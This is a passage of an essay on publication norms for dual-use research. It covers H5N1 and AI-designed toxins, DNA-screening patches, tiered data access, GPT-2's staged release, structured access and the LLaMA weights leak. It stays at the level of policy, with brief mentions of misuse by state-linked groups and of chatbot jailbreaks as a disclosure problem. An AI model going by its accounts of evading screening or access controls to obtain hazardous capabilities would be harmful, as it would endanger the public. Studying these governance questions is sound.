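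Supporters of full publication thought that the board undervalued monitoring. Officials who test samples from birds need to know which changes in the virus to look for. As Lewis and colleagues explain, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though never all in one strain. A similar virus might therefore arise naturally, and a laboratory that knew the warning signs could detect it sooner.

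The two sides also disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. Dividing 340 deaths by 577 cases gives a fatality rate of 59%, but the virologist Peter Palese objected that this counted only people ill enough to reach hospital. Others answered that surveys of exposed people supported a rate between 30% and 80%. Even 30% would be 12 times the 2.5% that Lewis and colleagues give for the 1918 pandemic. But rates among people who caught the bird virus may not hold for a form adapted to spread through the air, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how bad a release would have been.

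A third group thought the scientists should never have done the experiments. This objection came too late to settle what to do with the two finished papers, but it was the one that US funding policy addressed.

The board's first recommendation made sense only if the channel existed. Without it, redaction would have kept the details from the laboratories that monitor bird flu, while a skilled attacker would still have known that the goal was reachable and roughly who had reached it. This makes the board's reversal easier to defend, although the board justified it mainly by the revised manuscripts and the information's value for public health. Lewis and colleagues warn, much as Bostrom did, that trying to suppress a finding at a late stage can backfire.

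### When authors withhold details themselves

Researchers sometimes withheld details voluntarily. In 2013 a group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, the group kept the genetic sequence out of public databases because no antidote existed yet.

This precaution also meant that few other laboratories could work on an antidote. When some later received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. In this case, other scientists needed the missing information to find out whether the danger was real.

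In March 2022, Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Urbina and Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons. To prepare, the company used one of its drug-discovery models to look for toxic compounds. In less than six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

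The paper outlines the exercise and reports how long it took and how many molecules it generated. The researchers withheld the molecules themselves, and the company did not make any of them. The researchers admitted that, after decades of work in the field, they had been naive about misuse, and that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. Their proposals included a hotline for reporting suspected misuse and an online interface to control access to models.

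The objection to publishing at all is that the outline may have been the most useful part for an attacker. In Bostrom's terms, the outline is an idea hazard, because a chemist with similar software might need only the idea. The figure of 40,000 made it an attention hazard as well. But people who build such models could easily have the same idea themselves. The model's predictions may also be wrong, and someone would still have to make the substance. A confidential talk in Switzerland could have warned governments with much less publicity, but it would not have reached the other companies that owned similar models and had given misuse as little thought as Urbina's team.

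### The tiered access of 2025

Companies that make DNA to order are a natural checkpoint, because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody produces it. Most large ones check the customer and the requested sequence. More than 40 companies and organisations in 10 countries cooperate on these checks through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

In October 2023, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools could design variants of dangerous proteins that DNA manufacturers' screening software failed to flag. They handled the discovery much as security researchers handle a software flaw. According to a Microsoft podcast, they approached two manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test the problem, then shared their report with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A larger group spent two years developing and distributing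 patches. It described the process in a December 2024 preprint and published its main paper, by Wittmann and 11 colleagues, in *Science* on 2 October 2025. That was 706 days after the date on the first report, nearly eight times Project Zero's 90-day limit.

The patches greatly improved detection, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the work. Publishing the data was still risky, because some companies might not install the patches and the data could help someone look for remaining gaps. But other scientists needed the data to check the results and improve the software. The researchers therefore left the sensitive material out of the paper and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based organisation. IBBIS launched in 2024 and offers free screening software, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid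 screening policies* explains.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* sets out the arrangement. Any researcher may apply to IBBIS, giving their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. The material comes in tiers that match its potential for harm:

- The lowest-risk material consists of summaries.
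- Above that comes sensitive technical data.
- The most tightly held material is the software used in the study.

Successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving any material. IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the programme running indefinitely. As far as Microsoft knows, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information.

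Nearly all of this was missing in 2012. The NSABB had recommended a restricted channel without an organisation to run it, without rules for admission and without money to sustain it. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already submitted complete papers when the board proposed cutting material from them, whereas the Wittmann group designed its own restrictions and agreed them with *Science* before publication. The group also relies on a confidentiality agreement that applicants anywhere in the world can sign, so no government has to classify the data or treat it as an export.

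But a contract binds only the person who signs it. IBBIS is also not fully independent, because its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper and Microsoft funds the programme, so a rejected applicant might reasonably want someone else to review the decision. The 2025 case was also easier than H5N1 in two ways. Defenders already had a patch, and the people who most needed the data were a fairly small group of screening specialists, whereas flu laboratories worldwide had an interest in the H5N1 mutations and might have needed them urgently.

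Encryption can sometimes remove the need to choose who sees a dangerous list. The Secure DNA Project, which the MIT Media Lab launched in 2019, compares customers' DNA orders with a database of hazardous sequences while both are encrypted. A manufacturer can check an order without being able to read the database, which attackers could use as a guide. This is enough for routine screening, but a scientist testing how well the screening works still has to see some of the database's contents.

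### Grading biological data by hazard

The Wittmann group negotiated its arrangement for a single paper, but several proposals would set rules before researchers create the data. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025), a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked lawmakers to have the White House science office draw up a targeted framework for controlling biological data. She later co-wrote *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*. The article builds on a call to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology, which more than 100 researchers made after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

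*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) is a longer version by an overlapping team. It describes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which rank data by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | Data it would cover | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | Data that reveals general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who used what |
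| 2 | Data on worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on worrying traits of viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the known natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

In a secure environment, also called a trusted research environment, scientists run their programs where the data is held and cannot take the data away. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England and Wales already study patient records this way, though not at the scale needed to train large AI models.

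The argument for starting with data is that models depend on it. When developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, both did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Making the most dangerous data hard to get would also make it safer to release models with open weights, because outsiders could not easily add what the developers had left out. The weak point, which the team acknowledges, is the assumption that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from closely related data. If models learn to generalise from harmless data, the levels will need redrawing. The controls would also apply only to newly created data, so data that is already public would stay public.

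Cost is the most immediate objection. A small university laboratory could not afford to build a secure environment with enough computing power for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform and usage fees to support it afterwards, but the fees could deter the laboratories the platform is supposed to help. American biological data is also already hard to combine. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that it sits in separate silos, and proposes managed access partly to make more of it usable. A badly funded system of levels could create more silos.

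Restricting data also raises questions of fairness. The US National Institutes of Health already restricts human genetic data, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, attempts to block unpopular lines of research and little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose an independent Pathogen Data Board, guaranteed response times and appeals to a neutral body, and would apply the same rules to private companies. But they define their own levels in almost the same words they criticise in older US policies, which ask scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment. They expect the board to replace this wording with precise lists of viruses, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two committees could easily assign the same dataset to different levels.

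*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Washington-based security organisation NTI, proposes controlling access to the finished tools instead. Developers would match access to each tool's risk and verify that users are legitimate. This could cover a tool built from data that is already public, but it requires every developer to vet its users and doesn't work for tools with open weights.

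The objection about delay is hardest to answer in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on how the new virus entered human cells and escaped antibodies. Vaccine developers needed those results at once. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and continuing outbreak. Somebody would still have to declare the outbreak significant, and in its first weeks scientists are often still trying to find out whether it is. Once scientists had published data under the exemption, nobody could restrict it again when the outbreak ended.

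## GPT-2 and the debate over staged release, 2018 to 2021

Like biologists, AI researchers customarily publish their work openly, and many object when a journal or laboratory departs from this custom. In the late 2010s, some began to ask whether they might need to be more cautious with their own models.

### The malicious-use report of 2018

In February 2017, a workshop at the University of Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) presented the workshop's findings and further research by its 26 authors. It covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The authors expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets, and to make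 some new attacks possible.

Their main recommendations were general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people affected when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow practices from areas with more experience of dual-use work, such as computer security, and bring a wider range of people into the discussion.

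Brundage and colleagues also listed more specific ideas for changing how openly researchers publish, which they thought the field should explore:

- Pre-publication risk assessment, in which researchers consider how others could misuse a result before they release it. This would start in technical areas of special concern.
- Central access licensing, in which a developer keeps a system on its own computers and licenses others to use it.
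- Sharing arrangements that favour safety and security, for example by circulating some results only among trusted organisations.

OpenAI soon tried versions of the first and third ideas. Three of the 26 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were also among the seven who signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described implausible events, such as fires burning under water. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

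OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse, so it held back the full model, the training data and the training code. It released a much smaller model with a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce its work, but expected that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

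In its February announcement, OpenAI promised further discussion in six months but did not promise to release the full model. MIT Technology Review describes staged release as a revision OpenAI made in May. OpenAI then planned to publish larger and larger versions while selected partners studied the unreleased ones.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
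| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | A large set of sample texts from all four models, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A technical report and a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a document describing the model's biases |

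Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human help this took, and how soon others were likely to publish a similar model. It also looked at demand for beneficial uses, signs of actual misuse and advice from outside experts. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter version was riskier than the first one released but much less risky than the full model, and that many groups could already train something like it. OpenAI didn't say how much weight each factor carried or what result would have stopped the next release, so outsiders couldn't predict its decisions.

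Four institutions studied the larger models. Cornell University tested whether people believed the models' text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined misuse. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

In one of the Cornell tests, 72% of participants judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In August, OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

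By November, researchers at Cornell had also compared the model's sizes. On a credibility scale of 0 to 10, people gave the full model 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI cited the small gain from the last step as a reason to release the full model. The gain from the August step, from 355 million to 774 million, had been more than three times as large. If a developer judges each stage against the one before, it can reach a dangerous model through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

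OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model. Because people wrote most text online, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged text is human. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would need accuracy between 99.9% and 99.99%, and advised people to combine detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from. It released its detector to help researchers, although it recognised that attackers could use it too.

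The Middlebury centre found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for several ideologies. But during the nine months, OpenAI saw "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

By November, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 would have offered very little protection. OpenAI had kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The example was useful because it produced a sharing agreement, several independent studies and a public record of the reasoning. There is much less evidence that the delay prevented harm. Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, and the lack of visible misuse could equally mean that the original fears were exaggerated.

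### Replication and the charge of publicity-seeking

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. These conversations were awkward because each side had to talk candidly about unreleased systems and OpenAI often didn't know whom to approach. Several developers were also cautious. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided not to release its large GPT-2 model, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

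Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their replication of GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Gokaslan, report that the pair wanted to show how easily a malicious group could replicate the model, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay, since embargoes on software flaws often last only about a month. Even Project Zero's deadline is much shorter than nine months.

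A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, to study the threat and develop defences. The team published the code, gave the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he acknowledged the dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers need access to the tools to guard against misuse.

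The critics were right that withholding GPT-2 could not stop a capable and determined group from training a similar model. But in August, according to OpenAI, nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. For at least six months, the delay kept such a model from people who lacked the skill or computing power to train one, though it is unclear how much that mattered.

Others doubted OpenAI's motives. Whittlestone and Ovadya recount that three days after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy to create hype. The decision did attract press coverage, and the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs at OpenAI. A less hostile post from the teaching and research group fast.ai, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), made the case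 for release because that side had received little thoughtful attention, but its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen correctly.

OpenAI's announcement had already addressed such doubts. OpenAI was "not sure that it is the right decision today", but believed that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work, as biologists and security researchers already did. It wanted to test one approach in public before models became more powerful. These stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives, because a laboratory mainly seeking publicity could have given the same ones. Its later conduct is better evidence of good faith, although it may also have welcomed the attention. It gave outside researchers access to the larger models, published findings that pointed in both directions and then released the full model.

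### Who gains from a publication

The dispute over replication concerns only one of the factors that determine whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe set out to identify all of them. They consider only how publishing affects deliberate misuse, and leave aside the other benefits of science, such as economic growth and the chance for outsiders to see what laboratories are doing. A publication could therefore increase misuse and still be worthwhile.

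The help that attackers get depends on two things:

- Whether they would have the knowledge anyway, because they could discover it themselves or get it from other attackers.
- Whether they can use it. They have to come across the research, understand it and obtain whatever else an attack requires. Research meant for defence can also help them, as the design of a detector might.

The same two questions apply to defenders, who may already know of the danger or be unable to act on a warning. Three more factors affect how much they gain:

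- How many additional people will work on a solution after publication.
- Whether an effective solution exists, or the weakness is too basic to the system to remove.
- How hard it is to spread the solution. One company can change its own website overnight, but changing the habits of millions of people may take years.

An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a technique. Ten could discover it alone, another 30 could use it only if they read about it, and the remaining 60 could not use it even then. Publication raises the number of attackers who have the technique from 10 to 40, but it also lets defenders build a fix. If every attacker does equal harm and defenders could not have built the fix otherwise, publication reduces total harm only if the fix stops more than 30 of the 40 attackers, or 75%.

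More generally, if *A* attackers would have the knowledge anyway and publication adds *B* more, the fix has to stop a share of attacks greater than

*B* / (*A* + *B*).

If 50 attackers could have discovered the technique on their own and publication added only 20 more, the fix would need to stop 29% of attacks to offset the increase. Publication is safest when attackers are likely to discover the technique themselves and a good fix can reach nearly everyone.

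Researchers sometimes justify publishing because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this reason from their calculation. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt, since otherwise each group can use the others as an excuse. This is reasonable if groups can coordinate, as OpenAI tried to do with the other developers. But a laboratory acting alone can't make its rivals wait, and its restraint may only give them a head start.

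### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit AI

OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from software security. Many of its critics also took their arguments from that field, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders need to understand an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is poor protection.

These arguments are strong for software, where attackers can keep finding flaws on their own and patches are usually quick, complete and easy to distribute. In terms of the example, *A* is large and the fix stops most attacks.

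In other fields, publication may not help defenders. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, for example, would have helped more countries build nuclear weapons without helping anyone defend a city against them. Disclosure customs that work well in one field can also cause offence in another. When a computer scientist published a flaw in master-key systems, locksmiths called him irresponsible.

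Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are hard to fix because they exploit the way people deal with each other. Convincing fake text works because readers usually assume a person wrote what they are reading. Warning the public about fake text, like warning them about faked voices, puts the burden on them and may lead them to stop trusting true information as well.

Detection is a limited defense. Grover's team found that access to a detector could make fake articles harder to catch. Even an accurate detector may be too expensive or intrusive to use, for example if it has to monitor private phone calls. The defenders who could do most are often large technology companies, whose own AI researchers might have made the same discovery without the publication.

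Some attackers, such as government disinformation agencies, may be able to build their own models. But Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release only by what the most capable attackers can do, because many others have less talent and computing power. They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary. It relies on reasoning and selected examples, and does not measure how often publication has led to attacks or defences. The GPT-2 case did not provide that evidence either.

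Coordinated disclosure also needs someone to receive the report. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, points out that a software flaw usually has an obvious owner, such as Microsoft or Apple, but nobody is responsible for people being fooled by a realistic fake video. A researcher could notify people who work on detection, but anyone can claim to do that work. Checking those claims takes time and may lead to accusations of gatekeeping, and searching for the right people could reveal that the technology exists.

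This argument applies less well to a jailbreak of a particular chatbot. The chatbot has a developer to notify, and a developer that hosts the model can change it for every user at once. In these respects a jailbreak is more like a software flaw than fake news is. But if the weakness comes from how language models work in general, a complete repair may be impossible, and other developers' models may have the same weakness. How far the rules of software security apply to AI systems therefore depends on the flaw.

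### Choosing a form of release

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement about openness to different factual beliefs. People disagree about how the risk of misuse compares with the dangers of concentrating knowledge in a few laboratories, whether restrictions work when someone else can develop the same technology, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. The Brown students mainly doubted that restriction would work. OpenAI's case depended more on when more dangerous systems would arrive, because practising on GPT-2 made sense if later models would need real precautions, even if GPT-2 did not.

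Whittlestone and Ovadya also pose five questions for anyone designing a publication policy. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 gives an answer to each.

| Question | OpenAI's answer for GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| What forms of release are possible? | Smaller models and sample texts for everyone, larger models for partners |
| In what circumstances should each be used? | Larger models became public as OpenAI's estimate of the added risk fell |
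| What process should govern the decision? | An internal judgement, with outside advice and a published explanation |
| Who should be involved? | OpenAI, its research partners and other developers it consulted |
| Who should manage and fund the arrangement? | OpenAI ran it |

The last three answers are the least satisfactory, because the organisation that built the model also chose who could examine it and decided what their findings meant. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, suggests giving some of these powers to a neutral "staged release board", which would decide who got early access. This would bring in a wider range of testers, who would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

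A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on hosted computers before it released the weights. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years, so a leak can happen before researchers have learned much.

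### What machine-learning researchers thought

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers about publication in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, between OpenAI's third and fourth releases. They contacted 3,030 people whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of it.

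One survey question was whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of harmful effects. The survey defined this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publication. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect a real decision, such as whether to leave something out. Respondents were to consider how much of researchers' time this would take.

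Of the 373 people whose answers appear in the results, 20% strongly agreed, 39% somewhat agreed, 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% did not know. The 59% who agreed were supporting a fairly modest practice. An institution could meet the definition without any outside reviewer, and the question did not cover whether anyone should be able to block a paper against its authors' wishes.

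Survey respondents also rated how openly researchers should share parts of their work. Each respondent saw three parts, chosen at random from seven, and picked one of six answers for each. On the resulting scale, 5 means researchers must share the item every time, 4 means they need a very strong reason not to, and 3 means others should encourage them to share it.

| Part of the research | Average score |
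|---|---|
| General description of the methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

For the general description, 84% of respondents chose the strictest answer, that researchers must share it every time, compared with only 22% for the trained model. In its first release, OpenAI roughly matched this order by publishing a technical paper but withholding the full model, its data and its training code. The trained model's score of 3.46 is still above "encouraged to share", so respondents leaned towards openness even for models. However, the question was about research in general and did not mention dangerous work, and researchers may keep a model private for reasons other than concern about misuse, such as commercial value.

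Respondents who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support review before publication, but the survey found no clear sign that they wanted less sharing. These positions are compatible because a review can end in full publication. Zhang and colleagues warn that their sample may underrepresent people who work on products and seldom publish at these conferences. Compared with non-respondents, respondents were also more likely to work at universities and had less influential publication records on average.

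The survey's respondents put most trust in non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They trusted OpenAI, Google and Microsoft more than most other companies, but less than those scientific bodies. These results favour review by something like the neutral board over a laboratory's private judgement.

### The recommendations of 2021

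Conferences had started to experiment by then. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to discuss the broader effects of their work for the first time, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after consulting ethics advisers. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which followed two years of meetings with researchers and others, made six recommendations:

- Individual researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, its possible consequences and the computing power it took.
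- They should make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible harms earlier, ideally when a team is still forming its ideas.
- They should commend researchers who point out harmful consequences.
- Conferences and journals should assess whether authors have engaged seriously with the consequences of their work.
- They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper's risks justify withholding it.

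The figure for computing power is slightly dual-use. Readers can use it to see what they would need to reproduce a result, and anyone assessing the threat can use it to estimate which attackers could afford to do so. Replication had been central to the argument over GPT-2, but outsiders can judge how difficult it is only if authors disclose such details.

The Partnership wanted the amount of discussion to match the size of the advance. A paper reporting a minor improvement could cite earlier work on the risks, while a breakthrough would need fresh analysis. The Partnership acknowledged that a small improvement can sometimes push a harmful technology into widespread use, so it left such papers to the separate risk review, which could delay or withhold them. Ordinary reviewers would check only the quality of the discussion and would not have to decide whether the work was too dangerous to publish.

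Like the Fink committee in biology, the Partnership on AI favoured reviewing research early, while a team can still change its plans. Early review is harder in AI because many projects develop general abilities with no single use to assess. Internal reviewers may also gain from publishing or from secrecy. The Partnership suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, whom researchers could consult before deciding.

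The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership on AI warned that badly designed reviews could cause resentment, restrict legitimate research or create a false sense of security. Some researchers also feared that public discussion of risks would give attackers ideas. One possible remedy was to send that discussion to reviewers with the paper but leave it out of the published version.

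## Access through an interface or published weights, 2020 to 2025

OpenAI had to choose which of GPT-2's files to publish and when. In 2020 it kept all the files of its much larger successor, GPT-3, private and let approved customers use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI's computers and got GPT-3's continuation back.

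OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing it. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations other than large companies could have afforded to run a published copy. OpenAI also couldn't predict what people would do with GPT-3, so it wanted to be able to change or withdraw access later. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. Commercial interest and caution both favoured the API, so it is hard to tell from the decision which mattered more.

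OpenAI now had to decide who could use GPT-3 and for what. Before a customer's application went live, OpenAI asked who would use it, how the customer would deal with misuse, and how freely users could generate text. It was wary of applications that would write anything on request, and it promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam.

In comments to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-linked groups that were using its later models in cyberattacks. If OpenAI had published the weights, those groups could have run the models on their own computers without OpenAI's knowledge. But the groups could still turn to a model whose weights another developer had published.

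### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) turned this practice into a general theory in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model's abilities without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. DNA manufacturers do something similar when they screen orders instead of selling everyone an unrestricted synthesis machine.

A developer has to limit how people use its model and stop them from modifying or copying it to escape those limits. The ways to do this depend on where the model runs.

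| What the developer limits | If the model runs on the developer's computers | If the model runs on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Vetting of users, rules on permitted purposes, monitoring, and suspension of accounts that break the rules | Training that leaves out a dangerous ability, filters on the output, and licence keys that expire |
| Modification | Users never hold the weights, but the developer can vet and carry out changes they request | Designs that make the model work badly if someone alters its weights |
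| Copying | Protection against theft, and quotas that make it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers | Encryption of the weights, and methods that hide the model's structure |

Shevlane thinks protections are much stronger for hosted models than for models that run on a user's own machine. The developer of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it and change the rules after discovering a problem. Protections on a user's machine have to withstand anything a skilled owner tries.

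Shevlane also argues that withholding part of a model's files is a poor way to control its use. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either get no text or find replacement code online and get every reply, including the offensive ones. No selection of files would have allowed only the harmless replies. Shevlane sees the same problem with GPT-2, which was first released in a smaller version, because a smaller model is worse at both helpful and harmful tasks.

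Many university laboratories lack the money and staff to host a model. Shevlane therefore proposes a "GitHub for structured access", named after the website where programmers share code. This shared repository would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would make decisions more consistent and move some of them away from the companies that profit from access. The repository would still need funding and a way to hear complaints from people it turned down.

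The main objection to structured access is that it gives developers too much power. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user do as they like with it but gives the public no say in how others use it. Wider access may not help the weak much either, since an employee can't use workplace surveillance software on the boss. He proposes that governments or independent bodies set the rules of access. This answers the claim that openness automatically spreads power well, but it depends on outside rules that did not exist when OpenAI launched GPT-3, and the company wrote its own rules and judged its customers itself.

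### Six degrees of release

Developers have options besides offering a model through an API or publishing it in full. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face arranged the options on a scale, using models announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some chosen samples | Gopher, a language model from Google's sister company DeepMind |
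| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app where they can enter requests | Midjourney, an image generator |
| API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with tools to adapt the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, a language model from Meta |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, a language model by more than 1,000 researchers |

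Each step towards openness lets outsiders examine a system more thoroughly but makes misuse harder for the developer to control. Solaiman found that developers had released language models less openly since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies usually kept their more powerful models closed.

A developer can also restrict any of the middle levels to approved people. Solaiman warned that this is unreliable for downloadable models, because an approved researcher can send the files to someone else. Her paper appeared in February 2023, the same month Meta released LLaMA.

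### The LLaMA leak

LLaMA was a family of language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta invited academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories to apply for the weights, and decided on applications case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta chose these terms to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

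Within days of the announcement, someone posted a link to the files on the web forum 4chan, and anyone could download them. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page to mock the application process. Meta asked websites to remove copies on copyright grounds, and GitHub took at least one offline, but this did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. Meta still defended its approach as balancing responsibility and openness.

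Even with careful vetting, Meta would have struggled to prevent a leak. If it had approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would have been 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. One recipient who leaks downloadable weights can end the restriction for everyone, whereas a developer can stop a customer from misusing an API account by closing it.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, arguing that it should have expected the LLaMA leak and had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered providing access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers. They gave little evidence of serious harm from the leak. They mentioned people who used LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations,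 and a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA that went offline after giving false and troubling answers.

Meta made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, widely available instead of limiting access to an API. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the first LLaMA release to show how hard it is to enforce limits on who uses downloadable weights. They therefore count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if its licence excludes some users.

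### The dispute over open weights

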